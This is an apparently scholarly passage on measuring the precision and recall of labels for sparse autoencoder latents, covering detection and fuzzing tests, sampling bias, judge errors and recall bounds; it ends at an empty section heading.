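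Two latents from the study show that using either the strongest examples or examples from the whole activation range can fail badly. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, and the narrower one scored 0.74.

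Those scores average the accuracy on active and inactive contexts, so each one implies a minimum precision. A label that scores 0.74 must fit at least 48% of the active contexts, and it fits exactly 48% if it rejects every inactive one. For a score of 0.93, the minimum is 86%. A label about buffers probably rejects nearly all unrelated text, so the true precision is likely close to 48%. A few extra words in the label may therefore have nearly doubled the latent's apparent precision.

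The other latent showed the opposite pattern. Its strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. A random sample led to a vague label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely above chance. By the same arithmetic, the food label fits at least 78% of active contexts across all ten tenths. The weaker activations were mostly about food too, but the labeller failed to identify that theme from a random sample.

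A label written from the strongest examples may score poorly because it is too narrow, while one written from examples across the whole activation range may score poorly because the labeller missed an obvious pattern. Detection scoring takes little compute, so it is practical to write both labels and keep the better one. The final precision estimate should then come from fresh contexts, because choosing the better label on one sample biases its score on that sample upward.

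Many labelling methods still use only the strongest examples. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods, including its own, which show the labeller a latent's top 5, 10 or 20 examples.

### Finding the intruder, tenth by tenth

A low p_h in the weaker tenths can mean that the label is too narrow or that those activations have no theme. Tests without labels can help distinguish these cases. In the odd-one-out test of Paulo and Belrose, a program picks one of the tenths at random and takes four active texts from it. The fifth text, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one, and has random tokens highlighted so that the highlighting doesn't reveal it. A latent's score is its average over the tenths, so strong and weak activations count equally, as in a quantile-stratified sample.

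Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest tenth than in the weakest. It also varied widely between latents, with a third of the 56 scoring above 80% and one in seven scoring below 30%, not far above chance. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even in the weaker tenths.

The human scores for single latents are rough because the researchers judged only 10 to 20 sets of texts per latent, or one or two per tenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 50 sets per latent. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although it usually rated latents as less interpretable than the humans did.

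The intruder test measures whether active contexts have something in common, and p_h measures whether the label describes it. In the lighthouse latent's fifth tenth, only 20% of contexts mention a lighthouse. If most of the others are about harbours and buoys, a reader will still spot the intruder easily, and the label should be broader. If the others have nothing in common, the reader will do little better than guess, and rewording the label won't raise precision there, though a higher threshold might.

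### Ranking instead of sorting

Zhang and Wang propose replacing the yes-or-no question with a ranking. Their example is a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A test set drawn at random from the corpus will probably contain neither, so a judge given the label "Socrates" will correctly predict "inactive" every time. The label gets a perfect score even though it omits Los Angeles, and any other label for something rare would score just as well.

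Zhang and Wang's argument holds for random draws from the corpus, where a set of 200 contexts would contain no active context for the lighthouse latent 96% of the time. But they direct it at the detection test of Paulo and colleagues, which always includes active contexts from each tenth, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge in their appendix. Their criticism that yes-or-no tests ignore activation strength does apply to that test.

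An alternative method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), gives a judge a latent's label, of at most 15 words, and three texts with high, medium and low activation. The judge has to order the texts by activation without seeing the activations. The latent's score is the share of 20 such questions in which the judge gets the whole order right. A judge guessing at random would be right one time in six on average.

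In a controlled test, Zhang and Wang gave each of 80 synthetic latents a correct label and a false one. The false label swapped the contexts with high and medium activations but was still right about which contexts activated the latent. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 latents, predicting activations on a fixed scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. This is expected because the two labels differ only in how strongly they say each context activates the latent, which yes-or-no tests don't measure.

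A DAME score can't substitute for precision, because it depends on how well a judge can order examples by activation strength, which precision doesn't measure. For example, a latent might be active on every lighthouse and nothing else, with strengths that vary for no visible reason. Its precision would be 100%, but a judge could only guess the order and would score about 17%.

DAME also covers less of the range than its description suggests. The main text describes splitting all inputs into three groups by quantile. According to the appendix, however, the labeller gets the 20 strongest sequences, the next 20 form the high group, the 20 after that form the medium group, and the 20 weakest, which may include inactive ones, form the low group. For the lighthouse latent, the high and medium groups would consist entirely of lighthouses, and the low group would have almost none. A judge with the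 label "lighthouses" would rank the low text last, guess the order of the other two and score about 50%. The test would never include the other 1,920 active contexts, which contain 540 of the 600 lighthouses.

The "dominance" in the name refers to how the latents are chosen. A latent's dominance is its average share of the total activation on a token. Zhang and Wang rank latents by dominance and test 20 from each quarter, because a few latents account for much of the activation and a random sample would mostly miss them. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders and persisted when the researchers compared latents that were active equally often. An average over randomly chosen latents may therefore slightly overstate the score of the latents that matter most in the reconstruction.

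Rare latents are largely absent from these results. A latent must be active on at least 80 sequences to have enough examples for the four groups. At the settings the appendix describes as typical, the program scans 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, so a latent must be active on at least 5% of the sequences. The latent for Socrates and Los Angeles would be active on two or three tokens in the whole scan.

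## Why balanced samples hide the base rate

Estimating recall requires inactive contexts as well as active ones. Detection and fuzzing, the two most common automatic tests of labels, can include both, but in fixed proportions that are far from those of the corpus.

In detection, the judge decides whether each context fits the label. Paulo and colleagues use a language model as the judge and show it five shuffled contexts at a time. The correct answer is yes if the context activates the latent and no if it doesn't. The judge doesn't have to identify which token activated the latent.

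In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In a correctly marked context, these are the tokens that activated the latent, while in an incorrectly marked one, a program has put the markers elsewhere. Fuzzing and detection can disagree, as they did for one latent in the study whose label was about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could see that a marked "is" was such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain such verbs and the judge couldn't tell from the label which ones activate the latent.

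EleutherAI, the research group that developed both tests, described early versions in a July 2024 blog post. Its detection test used 50 active contexts, five from each tenth of the activations, and 20 random inactive ones. Its fuzzing test used 70 active contexts, 50 marked correctly and 20 incorrectly, and no inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 active and 100 inactive contexts for detection, and SAEBench uses four active sequences and ten random ones. The active share is therefore 29% to 71% in these detection tests, compared with 0.02% in the lighthouse corpus. Paulo and colleagues write that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data.

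### Apparent recall

Write s for the active share of a sample, p for the precision, and q for the share of inactive contexts that contain it (the earlier m). Out of n sampled contexts, about n × s × p are active and contain the concept, and about n × (1 − s) × q are inactive and contain it. The recall that a researcher would calculate from the sample is therefore

apparent recall = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

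Replacing s with the firing rate gives the earlier formula for the true recall. The latent, its label and the corpus determine p and q, but the researcher chooses s.

For the lighthouse latent, p is 30% and q is 0.004%. A sample of 100 active and 100 inactive contexts contains, on average, about 30 lighthouses in the active half and 0.004 in the inactive half. Recall computed from this sample is over 99.9%, while the true recall is 60%.

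Now suppose that lighthouses appear in 10,000 contexts instead of 1,000, and that the latent is still active on the same 600 of them. There are then 9,400 missed instances, and recall falls to 6%. But q is still only 0.094%, so nine out of ten samples of 100 inactive contexts would contain no lighthouse. The apparent recall barely changes:

| Active share of the sample (s) | Apparent recall, 1,000 lighthouse contexts | Apparent recall, 10,000 lighthouse contexts |
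|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1% | 98.7% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 24% |
| 0.02% (as in the corpus) | 60% | 6% |

The usual detection score, which averages the judge's accuracy on active and inactive contexts, is called balanced accuracy. With a judge that always recognises the concept, this is

balanced accuracy = [p + (1 − q)] / 2

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on s, but it also barely changes with the number of lighthouse contexts. It is 0.65 whether there are 1,000 or 10,000. For any rare concept, q is so close to zero that balanced accuracy is practically (1 + precision) / 2, so it adds nothing to a precision estimate. The score would fall to 0.64 only if lighthouses appeared in 2% of the inactive contexts, which would mean about 200,000 missed instances and a recall of 0.3%.

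Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes inactive contexts. This is true within the test set, but in the corpus it holds only for concepts common enough to appear in a hundred random contexts, such as the linking verbs.

### Top-and-random sampling

Earlier, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The score is the correlation between a neuron's predicted and actual activations on "top-and-random" text, which mixes the neuron's strongest examples with randomly drawn ones.

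Accounts differ on where the random examples come from. Paulo and colleagues say that researchers traditionally run simulation only on active examples, in which case it can't detect missed instances. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 strong examples and 25 drawn at random from all inputs. For the lighthouse latent, 25 random contexts would include an active one only about 0.5% of the time. So the test would usually compare the strongest activations with unrelated text and leave out the weaker activations, where most of the false alarms are.

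### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 metrics for this kind of weakness. For each neuron, they took the concept that fits it best and the yes-or-no labels showing which inputs contain that concept, then corrupted the labels in two ways. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes the concept too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

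If a neuron matches its concept perfectly, missing labels cut its precision to 50% and leave its recall at 100%. Extra labels cut its recall to 50% and leave its precision at 100%, so a metric that fails the extra-labels test can miss a halving of recall.

The researchers ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and are active on between 0.01% and about 50% of inputs. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if it did so for over 90% of neurons in both tests, real and simulated. The table gives these percentages for 11 of the metrics, with precision and recall in the classification sense:

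| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
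| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last five rows show the metrics that passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs that are active and contain the concept, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as a threshold varies. AUC, which failed, is the probability that a random active input gets a higher concept score than a random inactive one. Of the metrics not shown, two gave inconclusive results and the rest failed.

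Low firing rates cause most of the failures. When a simulated neuron with firing rate f matches its concept perfectly, the extra positives all fall on inactive inputs and make up a fraction f / (1 − f) of those inputs. Balanced accuracy gives the inactive inputs half the weight, so it drops by f / (2 × (1 − f)). That drop is 0.056 for a neuron active on 10% of inputs, but only 0.0001 for one that fires as rarely as the lighthouse latent. F1 drops by a third at any firing rate. The 60% for balanced accuracy in the last column is the average of 100% at each of the three highest firing rates in the simulation and 0% at each of the two lowest, 0.1% and 0.01%. Most sparse autoencoder latents have firing rates near the low end of this range.

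Real labels that are too broad don't add positives at random, so the researchers also tried replacing each ImageNet class with its parent category. Balanced accuracy then fell for 65% of the neurons, compared with none when the extra positives were random. Balanced accuracy still failed, but less badly, perhaps because a parent category is often far more than twice the size of the class.

Correlation shows the effect of sampling most clearly, because it passes the test on the full data and fails it on a top-and-random sample. With simulated neurons active on 1% of inputs, doubling the number of positives for the concept lowered the full-data score by 0.15 on average and the top-and-random score by 0.003. Almost all the extra positives fall outside the sample. A draw of 25 random inputs includes at least one of them about 22% of the time, and the top-and-random score fell in 23% of the simulations.

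In a second experiment, the researchers measured how reliably each metric ranks correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while its top-and-random version scored 0.66. The researchers caution that most of these neurons were in the final layer, where the correct concept is known, and may not be typical. They also think top-and-random sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for GPT-4 labels that had very high simulation scores.

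### Passing metrics on a balanced sample

F1 and the other four passed on data in its natural proportions. On a balanced sample, they fail in the same way as the rest:

| Metric | Corpus, 1,000 lighthouse contexts | Corpus, 10,000 | Balanced sample, 1,000 | Balanced sample, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 6% | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
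| Correlation | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Correlation has the same value in the first and third columns by coincidence. Switching from balanced accuracy to F1 does not help if the researcher keeps the 100 active and 100 inactive contexts.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling strong activations is harmless if the researcher corrects for it. In the balanced lighthouse sample, each active context has a sampling weight of 20 and each inactive one a weight of 99,980. With these weights, every metric in the table estimates its corpus value. But q is hard to estimate from a small sample, so the estimate of recall will be 100% if the inactive half contains no lighthouse and about 0.6% if it contains one.

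### Random inactive contexts are too easy

Balanced samples also favour broad labels. Suppose that all 2,000 active contexts of the lighthouse latent mention the sea, and so do 1% of the inactive ones. The label "the sea" would then score 0.995 on detection, while "lighthouses" scores 0.65. Yet nearly 100,000 contexts mention the sea without activating the latent, so the recall for "the sea" is 2%. The ranking reverses when F1 is calculated at corpus proportions, with 0.40 for "lighthouses" and 0.04 for "the sea".

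Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive contexts are so varied that they rarely contain the tokens that activate a given latent. These contexts therefore can't show whether the latent responds to a token everywhere or only in certain surroundings. For example, the label "stop" is too broad for Gao and colleagues' "don't stop" unit, but showing this requires inactive contexts that contain "stop", and a random sample will have few. EleutherAI had already written in 2024 that random counterexamples are "a weak signal for precision". What EleutherAI calls precision here is recall in the classification view.

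### Scoring without reading the label

In some stored fuzzing tests, a scorer can tell active from inactive contexts without a label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. The active contexts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the centre token is nearly always marked. In the inactive contexts, a program selected the tokens to mark, and the centre token was almost never among them.

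A rule that answers yes whenever the centre token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same items. A rule based only on the number of marks scores 0.969, because inactive contexts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in inactive contexts were at random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the judges on only about half of the runs. The result for the rule that counts marks is safer evidence, because it doesn't depend on where the marks are in inactive contexts.

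The judges showed little sign of using the centre mark. Each judge saw only 16 items in which the mark pointed to the wrong answer, and rarely followed it. Chen also compared simulation scores for 49 latents on stored text and on text without the position cue. Scores were higher on the stored text, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen used only one scoring model, and others might be more affected. Published rankings of latents may well be sound, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 is not in itself evidence that a label is good.

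EleutherAI's current library gives a different cue. It no longer centres the contexts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive contexts. A rule that rejects every context with that position marked scores 0.978. The judge can't use these particular rules in detection, which shows it no marks.

With top-and-random sets, much of a simulation score can come from separating strong sequences from random ones, without any knowledge of which tokens matter. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five strongest sequences first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels score 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the sequences, so it can't have used that order in its predictions.

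Chen recommends cutting contexts at random offsets, giving inactive contexts the same pattern of marks as active ones, and reporting the best score a rule can get without the label. Chen built a test with randomly cut contexts, but not one with matching marks. In the test with random cuts, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so the labels carry information. The recommended changes make it clearer whether a judge is using the label, but they leave the proportion of active contexts as artificial as before.

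### Hard negatives

Researchers can make the inactive half of a test harder by filling it with hard negatives, which are inactive contexts that resemble the active ones. One way to find them is to compare the directions that latents add to the reconstruction, since latents with similar directions tend to have related meanings. A context that activates a similar latent but not the one under test is likely to be a hard negative. For the lighthouse latent, such a context might be about a harbour or a buoy.

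In 2024, EleutherAI used the ten strongest examples from each of a latent's ten nearest neighbours as negatives. Balanced accuracy on detection fell from over 80% to about chance, and recovered as the neighbours became more distant. But similar latents are often active on the same text, and EleutherAI didn't remove those cases. Some of the supposed negatives therefore probably did activate the latent, and the judge lost points for correctly saying so.

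Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used only contexts in which the latent under test was inactive. Their paper is mainly about unusually large activations, but an appendix reports detection scores for 100 randomly chosen latents in each of eight language models. The judge saw up to 50 active contexts per latent, along with either 50 random inactive ones or up to 50 hard negatives. The score is the AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for standard autoencoders, with Qwen2.5-32B writing the labels and Mistral Small judging:

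| Model | Random inactive contexts | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Scores fell by varying amounts but stayed well above chance for every model, which suggests that mislabelled negatives explain part of the collapse in EleutherAI's scores. Labels for Gemma-2-9B scored 0.08 higher than labels for GPT-2 on random contexts, but this lead vanished on hard negatives, and also when the two language models swapped roles. The Gemma-2-9B labels seem to be better at ruling out unrelated text but no better at separating a latent from its neighbours.

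A lower score on hard negatives can have three causes. The judge may mistake a harbour for a lighthouse, the label may be broad enough to cover the neighbour's contexts, or the latent may have failed to fire on a context that fits its label. Feature absorption would produce many of these missed instances. For example, a latent for words that start with S might not fire on "short", which would then be a hard negative even though the judge would be right to answer yes. Someone has to read the contexts to tell these cases apart.

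Even after reading the hard negatives, a researcher can't use the share that contain the concept as q. Suppose similar latents are active in 50,000 of the contexts where the lighthouse latent is inactive, and these include 300 of the 400 missed instances. Then 0.6% of the hard negatives contain a lighthouse, which is 150 times the true q. Using 0.6% as q in the formula, with the corpus firing rate, gives a recall of 1%, when the true recall is 60%. Counting the lighthouses in a sample of 100 active contexts and 100 hard negatives instead gives an apparent recall of 98%.

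We need to know how much of the corpus the hard negatives represent. A program can count these 50,000 contexts, and multiplying that count by 0.6% gives 300 missed instances. The other 100 missed instances are scattered over the 9,948,000 contexts that no similar latent picked out.

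## Why the recall of a rare concept is hard to estimate

To estimate recall, a researcher has to multiply q, the tiny share of inactive contexts that contain the concept, by the huge number of inactive contexts, which gives an estimate of how many instances the latent missed. For the lighthouse latent, an error of 0.01 percentage points in q changes that estimate by 1,000, the total number of lighthouse contexts in the corpus.

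Only about one inactive context in 25,000 is a missed instance, so a uniform random sample usually contains none. Suppose a researcher reads 1,000 inactive contexts and already knows that 600 of the active ones contain lighthouses. These are the likely results:

| Missed instances in the sample | Chance | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4% | 9,998 | 5.7% |
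| 2 | 0.1% | 19,996 | 2.9% |

The true recall is 60%, and no possible result comes near it. The average estimate over many such samples would be 96%.

Searches of document collections have the same bias. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a search that retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents and leaves the other 3,000 among 100,000 unretrieved documents. With samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the recall estimate averages 31%, but the true recall is 25%. The estimate is too high on average because undercounting the misses changes it more than overcounting them by the same amount. The unretrieved sample should contain about three relevant documents. Finding none raises the estimate to 100%, while finding six lowers it only to 14%.

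### The rule of three

A sample without any missed instances still limits how common they can be. The chance that n random inactive contexts all lack the concept is (1 − q)^n. The upper 95% limit on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

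q ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

If the researcher reads 1,000 inactive contexts and finds no missed instances, the upper limit on q is 0.3%. The corpus could then contain up to about 30,000 missed instances, which would make recall 600 / 30,600, or 2%. The sample is also consistent with no missed instances, so recall could be anywhere from about 2% to 100%. If the researcher read 10,000 contexts and found no missed instances, the lower limit on recall would rise only to 17%.

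The point estimate of 100% is therefore very weak evidence that recall is high. A latent with perfect recall would always produce this estimate, and the lighthouse latent produces it in 96% of samples. Even if the corpus had 9,400 missed instances and recall were 6%, the estimate would still be 100% in 39% of samples. A sample with no missed instances is thus only about two and a half times as likely with perfect recall as with a recall of 6%.

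Smaller samples are also more likely to give a perfect recall estimate. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search systems by the point estimate therefore have a perverse incentive to sample less, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a document the system missed. The standard normal error bars don't show this uncertainty, because they have zero width when the estimate is 100%.

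### Judge errors

The calculations so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge recognises every lighthouse but also reports one in 1% of the contexts that have none. Among the inactive contexts, the judge then reports about 100,000 false instances along with the 400 real ones, and estimated recall drops from 60% to 0.6%. Estimated precision barely changes, from 30% to 30.7%, because only 1,400 active contexts have no lighthouse, and the judge mislabels 14 of them.

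With this judge, even a perfect latent, active on all 1,000 lighthouse contexts and nothing else, would have an estimated recall of 1%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model is used to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks the site's rules. If 0.1% of views go to such content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms. For the inactive lighthouse contexts, about half of the judge's flags would be false alarms at a false positive rate of only 1 in 25,000. By the rule of three, showing that a judge's false positive rate is no higher than that would take about 75,000 concept-free contexts without an error.

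Human judges have the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% for single raters on Mechanical Turk, even though their study used clear concepts such as lizards. If those errors were equally common on images with and without the concept, and the same rate applied to the lighthouse corpus, the raters would report about 1.3 million false instances. Combining several raters' judgments reduces these errors.

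A judge may make fewer errors on random text than these figures suggest. Dobi and colleagues report that most of their model's false positives are borderline cases. A judge looking for text about lighthouses would probably make most of its mistakes on foghorns and harbours, and few on recipes or tax advice. Its average error rate over the whole corpus could be well below 1%, but it would still have to be extremely low for the recall estimate to be accurate.

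Instances the judge overlooks distort the estimate less. If the judge misses 10% of lighthouses everywhere and makes no other mistakes, the counts become 540 and 360, and recall is still 60%. The estimate becomes too high when the instances the latent misses are harder for the judge to recognise than the ones it fires on. This seems likely, because both the latent and the judge could miss a brief or indirect mention. A judge who recognised all 600 lighthouses the latent fires on, but only half of the 400 it misses, would put recall at 75%.

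A stricter prompt usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Dobi and colleagues minimise false positives as long as the model still catches enough real violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks conversations with transaction agents, and reports that it caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. On one dataset the model reported no defects, and the paper concludes that the true rate can't be inferred from a near-zero reported rate.

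A researcher who knows how sensitive the judge is can still set an upper limit on missed instances when the judge finds none. If the judge recognises a share r of real instances and finds none in n inactive contexts, the upper limit on q, the share of inactive contexts that contain the concept, is about 3 / (n × r). With r at 20% and 1,000 inactive contexts, the limit is 1.5%, or 150,000 missed instances. The lower limit on recall is then 0.4%, compared with 2% for a judge who recognises every instance.

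### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the researcher knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra can remove the bias. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening. Write r for the share of real instances that the judge recognises and e for the share of concept-free contexts that the judge wrongly accepts. The share of inactive contexts that the judge accepts is

observed = r × q + e × (1 − q)

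and solving for q gives

q = (observed − e) / (r − e)

The judge with r = 100% and e = 1% accepts 1.004% of the inactive lighthouse contexts. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 99% gives 0.004%, which is correct. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in e changes the result completely. The table uses the same observed share with slightly different values of e:

| Assumed e | Missed instances | Recall |
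|---|---|---|
| 0.98% | 2,419 | 20% |
| 0.99% | 1,410 | 30% |
| 1.00% | 400 | 60% |
| 1.01% | −610 | impossible |

To measure e, someone has to check the judge's answers on contexts that really lack the concept. After a million of these checks, the standard error would still be about 0.01 percentage points, the same as the step between rows. Reading a million random inactive contexts with the same care would also turn up about 40 missed instances. Scaling up that count would give a recall estimate of 60% with a standard error of about four points, which is far better than the correction can do.

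The correction can be unreliable even when the prevalence and error rate are similar, as some examples in the medical literature show. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test gave a false positive for one of 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

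*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara county, where 50 of 3,330 volunteers tested positive. The early validation data included three false positives among 371 known negatives, and with those data all but one of the paper's confidence intervals for prevalence included zero. The false positive rate was about half the observed positive rate in that survey, whereas it is 99.6% of the observed rate for the lighthouse judge.

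A corrected estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below e (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). Researchers often replace negative values with zero. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this makes the estimate too high on average in simulations with prevalence of at most 5% and a false positive rate of at least 5%. The effect is worse for recall, because an estimate of zero missed instances gives a recall of 100%. This would happen for the lighthouse latent about a third of the time, even with a million checked contexts and a judge who has read the entire corpus.

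Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for benchmarks and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in r and e. In one of their examples, about 200 human-checked answers are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. That may be enough for a chatbot's accuracy, but an interval 0.1 wide for q would span a million contexts. Their variance formula also shows that when the true rate is close to zero, uncertainty about r hardly matters, so nearly all the checked examples should be ones without the concept.

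The checked examples also need to come from the text being measured. Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates on random subsamples of the same draw they use for the measurement, because a convenient validation set can have a different mix of easy and hard cases.

### What the data leave open

If a sample of contexts where the latent is inactive contains no lighthouse, the corpus could have no missed instances or 5,000, and the active contexts provide no way to tell which. Such data put bounds on recall but can't determine it, even with a larger judge budget or a better formula.

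Even the bounds depend on how the researcher drew the sample. The rule of three works because every inactive context had the same chance of selection. If the researcher had instead picked 1,000 inactive contexts by convenience, all of the roughly 9,997,000 others could in principle contain lighthouses, so the only certain lower limit on recall would be 0.006%.

To estimate recall precisely, researchers have to list every instance of the concept in the corpus or draw a random sample, with known selection probabilities, that contains enough of them. A classifier that takes little compute can guide the sampling. If the concept is lighthouses, a collection of texts about lighthouses would supply plenty of instances, but they may not be typical of those in the corpus.

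A program can list every occurrence of a concept if it can recognise the concept. Gao and colleagues replaced written labels with patterns of tokens, some with wildcards. For one latent, they report values equivalent to a recall of 97% and a precision of 56%. The approach suits latents for particular phrases, but a passage can describe a lighthouse without using any predictable words. Having people check every example is expensive even for a modest dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues put the cost at about $600 for one neuron and one label, with three raters per image.

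Estimating prevalence first doesn't help either. Recall equals precision × firing rate / prevalence, so a researcher could estimate prevalence from a random sample of the whole corpus and calculate recall without sampling inactive contexts separately. But only one context in 10,000 contains a lighthouse, so a random sample of 1,000 would include none about 90% of the time. Lawyers have tried a similar method called eRecall, which combines an estimate of all relevant documents with an estimate of those the search missed. "eRecall: No Free Lunch", an article summarised by ComplexDiscovery, showed that eRecall requires reviewing as many documents as the direct method for the same certainty.

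Two latents with the same label share an unknown prevalence, which cancels when one recall is divided by the other. Suppose a second lighthouse latent is active on 3,000 contexts with a precision of 25%. It is then active on 750 lighthouse contexts, compared with 600 for the first, so its recall is 1.25 times as high, even though neither recall is known. A researcher can therefore rank latents for the same concept by recall using only active contexts, as long as the judge applies the same standard to all of them.

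### Recall in legal discovery

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades, because parties to a lawsuit often have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Retrieved documents correspond to contexts where the latent is active, and relevant documents to contexts that contain the concept. Ten years after a widely cited test of IBM's STAIRS search system, Blair identified five major types of uncertainty in recall estimates. *In Legal Search Exact Recall Can Never Be Known* (e-Discovery Team, 2014) argues that a sample can only give a probable range for recall.

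Webber compared nine ways to calculate that range. In simulations based on real legal searches, 95% intervals from the usual normal approximation contained the true recall only 86% of the time, while those from the method he recommends contained it 95% of the time. His recommended method draws many plausible pairs of values for the number of relevant documents retrieved and the number missed, then calculates recall for each pair. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

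The difference can change how a search is judged. For one system in a 2009 evaluation, the normal method gave a recall interval of 83% to 90%, while Webber's gave 62% to 88%. For another, the normal method gave an upper limit of 107%, although the system had missed several documents known to be relevant. Both problems arise when the sample from the unretrieved documents contains few or no relevant ones, as is usual for a latent.

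Webber's method needs a prior, which is an assumption made before looking at the sample about how common relevant documents are. The choice of prior hardly matters with plenty of data, but it determines the estimate when a sample of 1,000 inactive contexts contains no lighthouse. Webber's preferred prior puts the middle of the plausible values for the lighthouse latent's recall at about 21%, while a uniform prior puts it at about 8%. Both priors give wide intervals that include the true recall of 60%, so the interval is worth reporting, but not its midpoint.

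His tests don't cover concepts as rare as the lighthouse, though. The simulated collections had at least 0.3% relevant documents, 30 times the prevalence of lighthouses. The legal simulations used an average of about 3,170 judgements on unretrieved documents. A sample of that size would contain none of the latent's 400 missed instances 88% of the time. A law firm can make thousands of judgements for one important search, but a researcher with millions of latents can't do that for each one.

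Webber's advice on allocating judgements still applies. Most should usually go to the unretrieved side, although this makes the precision estimate less certain. He also warns that even a low false-positive rate among assessors can drastically inflate the estimated number of relevant documents, and that tighter bounds often rest on stronger assumptions. Capture–recapture, for example, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches and, in its simplest form, assumes that they miss documents independently. Two lighthouse latents would probably miss many of the same indirect mentions, so the method would underestimate the total and overestimate recall.

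### Latents that really miss the concept

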